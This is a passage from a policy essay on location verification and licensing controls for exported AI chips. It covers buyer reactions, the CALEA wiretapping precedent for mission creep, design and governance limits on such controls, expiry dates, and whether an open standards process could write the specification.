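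Buyers' behavior so far mostly supports the reply. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Huawei equipment from its systems as it sought closer ties with American suppliers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. In Malaysia, a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that a national AI project would use Huawei's Ascend chips, but withdrew the remarks a day later.

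European governments often talk about technological independence, but JUPITER, the supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. That is stronger evidence of a lack of alternatives than of how Europeans would respond to tracking, because nobody had made location checks a condition of buying the chips. None of these buyers had to choose between a chip with a control and an equally good one without it.

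Washington has also made it riskier to choose Huawei. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules. Companies in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur may therefore welcome a location check that helps them get an American export licence. But the Chip Security Act does not oblige Commerce to approve more sales in return. If buyers accept the checks and still can't get the chips, the argument that verification opens markets will be much weaker.

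Whether buyers would refuse a control also depends on its type. A company that already tells the Commerce Department where its chips are gives up little by letting a server confirm their location. A foreign defence ministry or hospital would have a much stronger reason to avoid a chip that Washington could switch off, even if the alternative were slower. For now, the shortage of Chinese chips leaves most buyers little choice, but Huawei's shipments within China nearly doubled in a year. If they keep growing at that rate, some customers who accept American controls in 2027 could have a viable alternative before their American chips wear out.

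## How could a chip control be kept to its stated purpose?

A company that accepts a location check on chips it buys in 2027 may still be running those chips in 2031, when the check may do something else. Other controls have expanded beyond their original limits. CALEA, the American wiretapping law, covered telephone networks when Congress passed it in 1994, and by 2006 it also covered most internet connections.

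### How a telephone law reached the internet

CALEA exempted "information services", but a clause for new technology let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, treat another company as a telephone carrier. For that, the company had to carry or switch communications, its service had to replace a substantial part of local telephone service, and including it had to be in the public interest.

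In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply the Act to broadband and internet calls. The FCC agreed the next year. It relied on the clause for new technology, which it had never used before, according to the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005).

Internet calls fitted the clause easily because they do the same job as telephone calls. Broadband needed a more inventive argument, so the FCC reasoned that it had replaced one use of the telephone network, dialling in to the internet. To get round the exemption, the FCC called broadband a hybrid, with CALEA applying to the part that carries data but not to services such as email storage and web hosting.

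The FCC had taken a different view in 2002, when it ruled that broadband over cable was a single information service under another telecoms law with an almost identical definition. A group led by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, argued in court that the same words should mean the same thing in both laws.

The challengers lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). The majority found that the laws differed in wording and purpose, and that a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if another reading was better. Judge Harry Edwards, dissenting, would have let the FCC cover internet calls. But he thought that separating out the network part of information services left their exemption with nothing to exempt, because every information service travels over a network.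 He wrote that the FCC should ask Congress if it wanted more power. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, said the ruling went against what Congress had intended, according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*.

The sponsor's intentions therefore gave little protection against expansion, because the law contained a clause that allowed it. The Chip Security Act has a similar clause, which would let Commerce require stronger mechanisms after a two-year study. But CALEA's function did not change when police became able to tap more kinds of network. The same wiretapping laws applied, and private networks stayed exempt. The case is good evidence that a control can spread to more equipment, but weaker evidence that a reporting control will become one that disables equipment.

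An agency would also find such a case harder to win today, because the Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in 2024. Chip rules may be an exception, because American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review. An exporter who thought Commerce had read the Chip Security Act too broadly might struggle to get a court to hear the case.

### From location checks to operating licences

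Bill Foster, a leading sponsor of chip-control legislation, already plans to change what the control does. In May 2025 Reuters reported that he wanted rules on tracking exported chips and on stopping them from starting up without a proper export licence. The bill introduced later that month required tracking, but it required only a study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips. Under the stricter bill he plans for 2027, an advanced GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes his prediction of "a lot of political pressure" on companies after the Megaspeed affair.

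Foster, one of the current bill's sponsors, has said openly that he wants to go further, so a buyer can hardly treat the bill's limits as permanent. IAPS also suggested, in its 2024 proposal for location checks, that regulators might later remotely lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. The controls might come to cover more chips, too. Foster's 2025 plan concerned export licences, but his newer one would reportedly require licences to "operate" advanced GPUs, which could include those in American data centres.

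A location system would supply much of what a licensing system needs: a key that identifies each chip, a register of who should have it, and servers that exchange messages with it. The main missing part is a rule in the chip that stops it from working without approval. An engineer quoted by Semiconductor Engineering described how a security processor could make location measurements part of the boot process, the checks a chip runs as it starts. If a chip already won't start in the wrong place, the manufacturer would need to change little to stop it from starting without a licence.

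Adding licences is harder if the location software only passes on a random number and returns the chip's signature. That software can't control whether the chip starts, so the manufacturer would have to add the licence rule to the chip's firmware and get owners to install the update. Existing chips also have few spare fuses for recording used licences. The manufacturer can mostly avoid both problems by planning for licensing when it designs a new chip. The designs companies choose for the first location checks will therefore affect how easily a later Congress could add licences.

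### Limits in the design

The most direct limit is to leave out the disabling function. A manufacturer could separate the part of the chip that answers pings from the circuits that start or stop the chip, so that nobody could shut chips down by taking over the location servers. The manufacturer could still add a shut-off in a later update to the chip's main firmware, unless part of that firmware were permanently fixed. Even so, leaving the function out would delay any expansion of the control, and someone would have to make a new decision to add it.

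Publishing the specification would let outsiders see which messages the chip accepts and what it sends back. Published code is more useful if owners can confirm that their chips run it, and attestation can help them do so. The owner compiles the published code, calculates its digital fingerprint, and compares that with the fingerprint the chip signs for the code it is running. If an update contained an unpublished function, the two fingerprints would differ. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed that owners compile FlexHEG's firmware updates themselves from open code. The comparison would not reveal a hidden circuit, though. An owner who discovered an unpublished function might also have to accept it to get an urgent security fix in the same update.

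Independent experts could also test the design before anyone has to use it. Blaze found the weakness in Clipper's short check only after the government had approved the standard. Baker and colleagues want thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for a chip's security features, and suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a NIST contest could look for ways to break verification systems. But a review covers only the version the experts saw. Reviewing every update would solve that but delay security fixes. If urgent fixes were exempt, a manufacturer or government could try to pass off a new function as an urgent fix.

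Data minimisation means collecting no more than the purpose requires. The landmark server needs the chip's public key and the time of its reply, but not the owner's name. Nobody needs the chip's address until the chip has failed the check repeatedly. If companies run the checks themselves, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects, the government needs none of this data until a company confirms a diversion.

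A later government cannot demand data that nobody collected, though a new rule could require operators to collect more from then on. But investigators need some past records to tell whether a slow reply is part of a pattern. A reasonable compromise might be to delete records of successful checks after a month and keep records of failed ones for a year.

### Who runs the servers and holds the keys

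Nvidia runs the largest location system now in use. As Martin reports, it announced a new team for national security and global intelligence on the same day that it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia knows its chips better than anyone else, but it earns money from the customers it is checking, so it has a reason to overlook suspicious results. It could also learn a lot from data about how customers use their chips.

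To avoid such conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a certified third party run both the landmark servers and the servers that receive reports. This would keep Nvidia from judging its own sales, but it would restrain the government less, because BIS could make new functions a condition of certification. It would be harder for BIS to do this quietly if it had to publish those conditions and the operator could challenge them.

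| Who runs the system | What this helps to prevent | How it could still expand |
|---|---|---|
| **The manufacturer** | Direct government access to customers' data | The manufacturer changes its terms, or a government orders it to |
| **A certified third party** | The manufacturer overlooking its own customers' violations | BIS adds conditions to the certificate |
| **BIS** | Commercial use of the data | The bureau shares the data with other agencies |
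| **Several governments together** | One government changing the rules alone | Enough of them agree on a stricter rule |

Joint control is most useful for functions that can stop a chip. Baker and colleagues advise particular caution when a verification mechanism can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. FlexHEG would require several signatures for each change to its rules.

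That still doesn't protect owners if the governments agree with one another. Petrie and colleagues worried that compulsory updates could become a "ratchet" that only tightens the rules. They suggested letting every chip return at any time to a permanently approved basic version, which might limit only how many chips can work together.

Suppose the basic version allows groups of up to 128 chips, and the governments then require owners to report all their training data. A university with 64 chips could return to the basic version and lose nothing. If a cloud company with 10,000 linked chips did the same, it could no longer use them to train large models, so it would probably accept the new rule. The option to return would therefore protect small users much better than large ones. It would also create a security risk, because an attacker could exploit any flaw in the basic version for as long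 as chips were allowed to run it.

The governments could also change the basic version for chips that have not left the factory. Limits built into today's chips cannot bind the designers of the next generation, which is one reason to put limits in law as well.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date in the law would make Congress vote again to keep the control. The Patriot Act of 2001 is mixed evidence that this works. Congress gave many of the Act's surveillance powers expiry dates, then made most of them permanent in 2006. But the National Security Agency had used one of the powers that stayed temporary to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and when that power lapsed in June 2015, Congress restored it the next day in a law that ended the bulk collection.

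A chip control's code would stay on the chip after the law behind it expired. Owners would need a way to switch the function off, which the law could require manufacturers to provide. For a location check, this would do little harm even before the law expired, because an owner who switched it off early would attract an inspection. But an owner who could switch off a licence requirement would never need a licence.

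A manufacturer could also keep the control as a condition of sale after a law requiring it expired. Nvidia imposed Fleet Intelligence without an Act of Congress, so it would not have to drop that requirement when an Act expired.

### Designing for a dispute that continues

These limits all rest on the assumption that people will keep fighting over the control after it is in use. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) made that assumption the starting point for design. David Clark had helped to develop the end-to-end argument and the IETF's creed of rough consensus. By 2002 the internet's users, companies and governments no longer shared a purpose, and Clark and colleagues thought engineers should stop trying to settle their conflicts in advance. They expected that "rigid designs will be broken", so their main advice was to let the outcome differ from place to place.

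They also advised separating functions that people will fight over from those they won't, even if the result is less efficient. In the internet's naming system, for example, a company's website name both identifies a machine and displays a trademark, so legal fights over trademarks have become tied up with the task of finding computers. Trademark disputes would have disrupted much less if separate systems had handled the two functions. They recommended letting people choose which third parties to rely on, and considering whether others can see each party's choices.

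In a rigid design, an accelerator in a Malaysian data centre would use a single piece of firmware to handle location pings, security updates and start-up checks, and it would answer only Nvidia's servers. An owner who objected to the pings could avoid them only by refusing the firmware, and would lose the security updates too.

A design that followed "Tussle in Cyberspace" would give location replies their own component and their own key. The owner could switch this component off and accept visits from an inspector instead, and the chip would keep running and receiving security updates. The owner could also choose between several certified operators, perhaps one in Malaysia and one in Japan, and read a log of every ping. If Malaysia's government later objected to pings, data centres there could change to inspections while those in Japan kept using pings. The location component could not stop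 the chip, so if Washington wanted to require operating licences, it would have to ask publicly for a new component.

The advice does not fit export controls perfectly. A smuggler who could choose any operator would choose a dishonest one, so the choice has to be limited to certified operators. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that some conflicts have no solution that suits both sides. The United States and a Chinese buyer of smuggled chips have such a conflict, and Washington does not want its outcome to vary. Clark and colleagues' prediction that rigid designs break also comes from networks, where users can often send traffic around a barrier. A chip's owner would have to break into the hardware or firmware to get around a control, so a badly designed control could last much longer in a chip than in a network.

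### Could an open process write the standard?

An open standards group could review a design, publish it and separate its functions before any government made it compulsory. Some of this work already exists. In April 2025 the IETF published RFC 9711, a common format for signed attestations with an optional field for a device's latitude and longitude. The device fills in that field itself, so the format does not provide independent evidence of location the way a timed ping does. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have worked since 2022 on Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a data-centre chip that protects its identity and records which firmware it loads.

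A public standard for location checks would not need the full design of Nvidia's accelerators, which the company will not publish. The standard could cover the messages, how servers measure time, what data they keep, and which functions the location component must not have. The check's security depends on the secret key and the speed of light, so publishing the method gives a smuggler little help. Outsiders would still have to trust the manufacturer about the circuits that protect the key.

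Speed is a bigger problem. The IETF took more than four years to write TLS 1.3, whereas Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, and the Chip Security Act would give Commerce one year to require the first mechanisms. CSET's proposed testing period would allow more time, and a standards group could use it to compare working systems, much as IETF engineers did with QUIC.

Rivalry between states is harder to deal with. Huawei's engineers take part in the IETF and could reasonably object that a control meant to keep chips out of China does not serve all the internet's users. Under the IETF's rules, the group would have to answer that objection on its merits. A group limited to American companies and allied governments would avoid the argument, but it would lose the reviewers with the strongest motive to find a hidden shut-off, so foreign buyers might trust its work less.

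An open process would therefore suit a treaty better than an export control. If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, each would want its own engineers to examine the chips, and a design both had examined would be worth waiting for. For export controls, Congress and the Commerce Department would still decide whether chips must report their location. A standards group could then specify how the chips report it and publish the design, as the IETF asked companies to do with the wiretapping systems they built.
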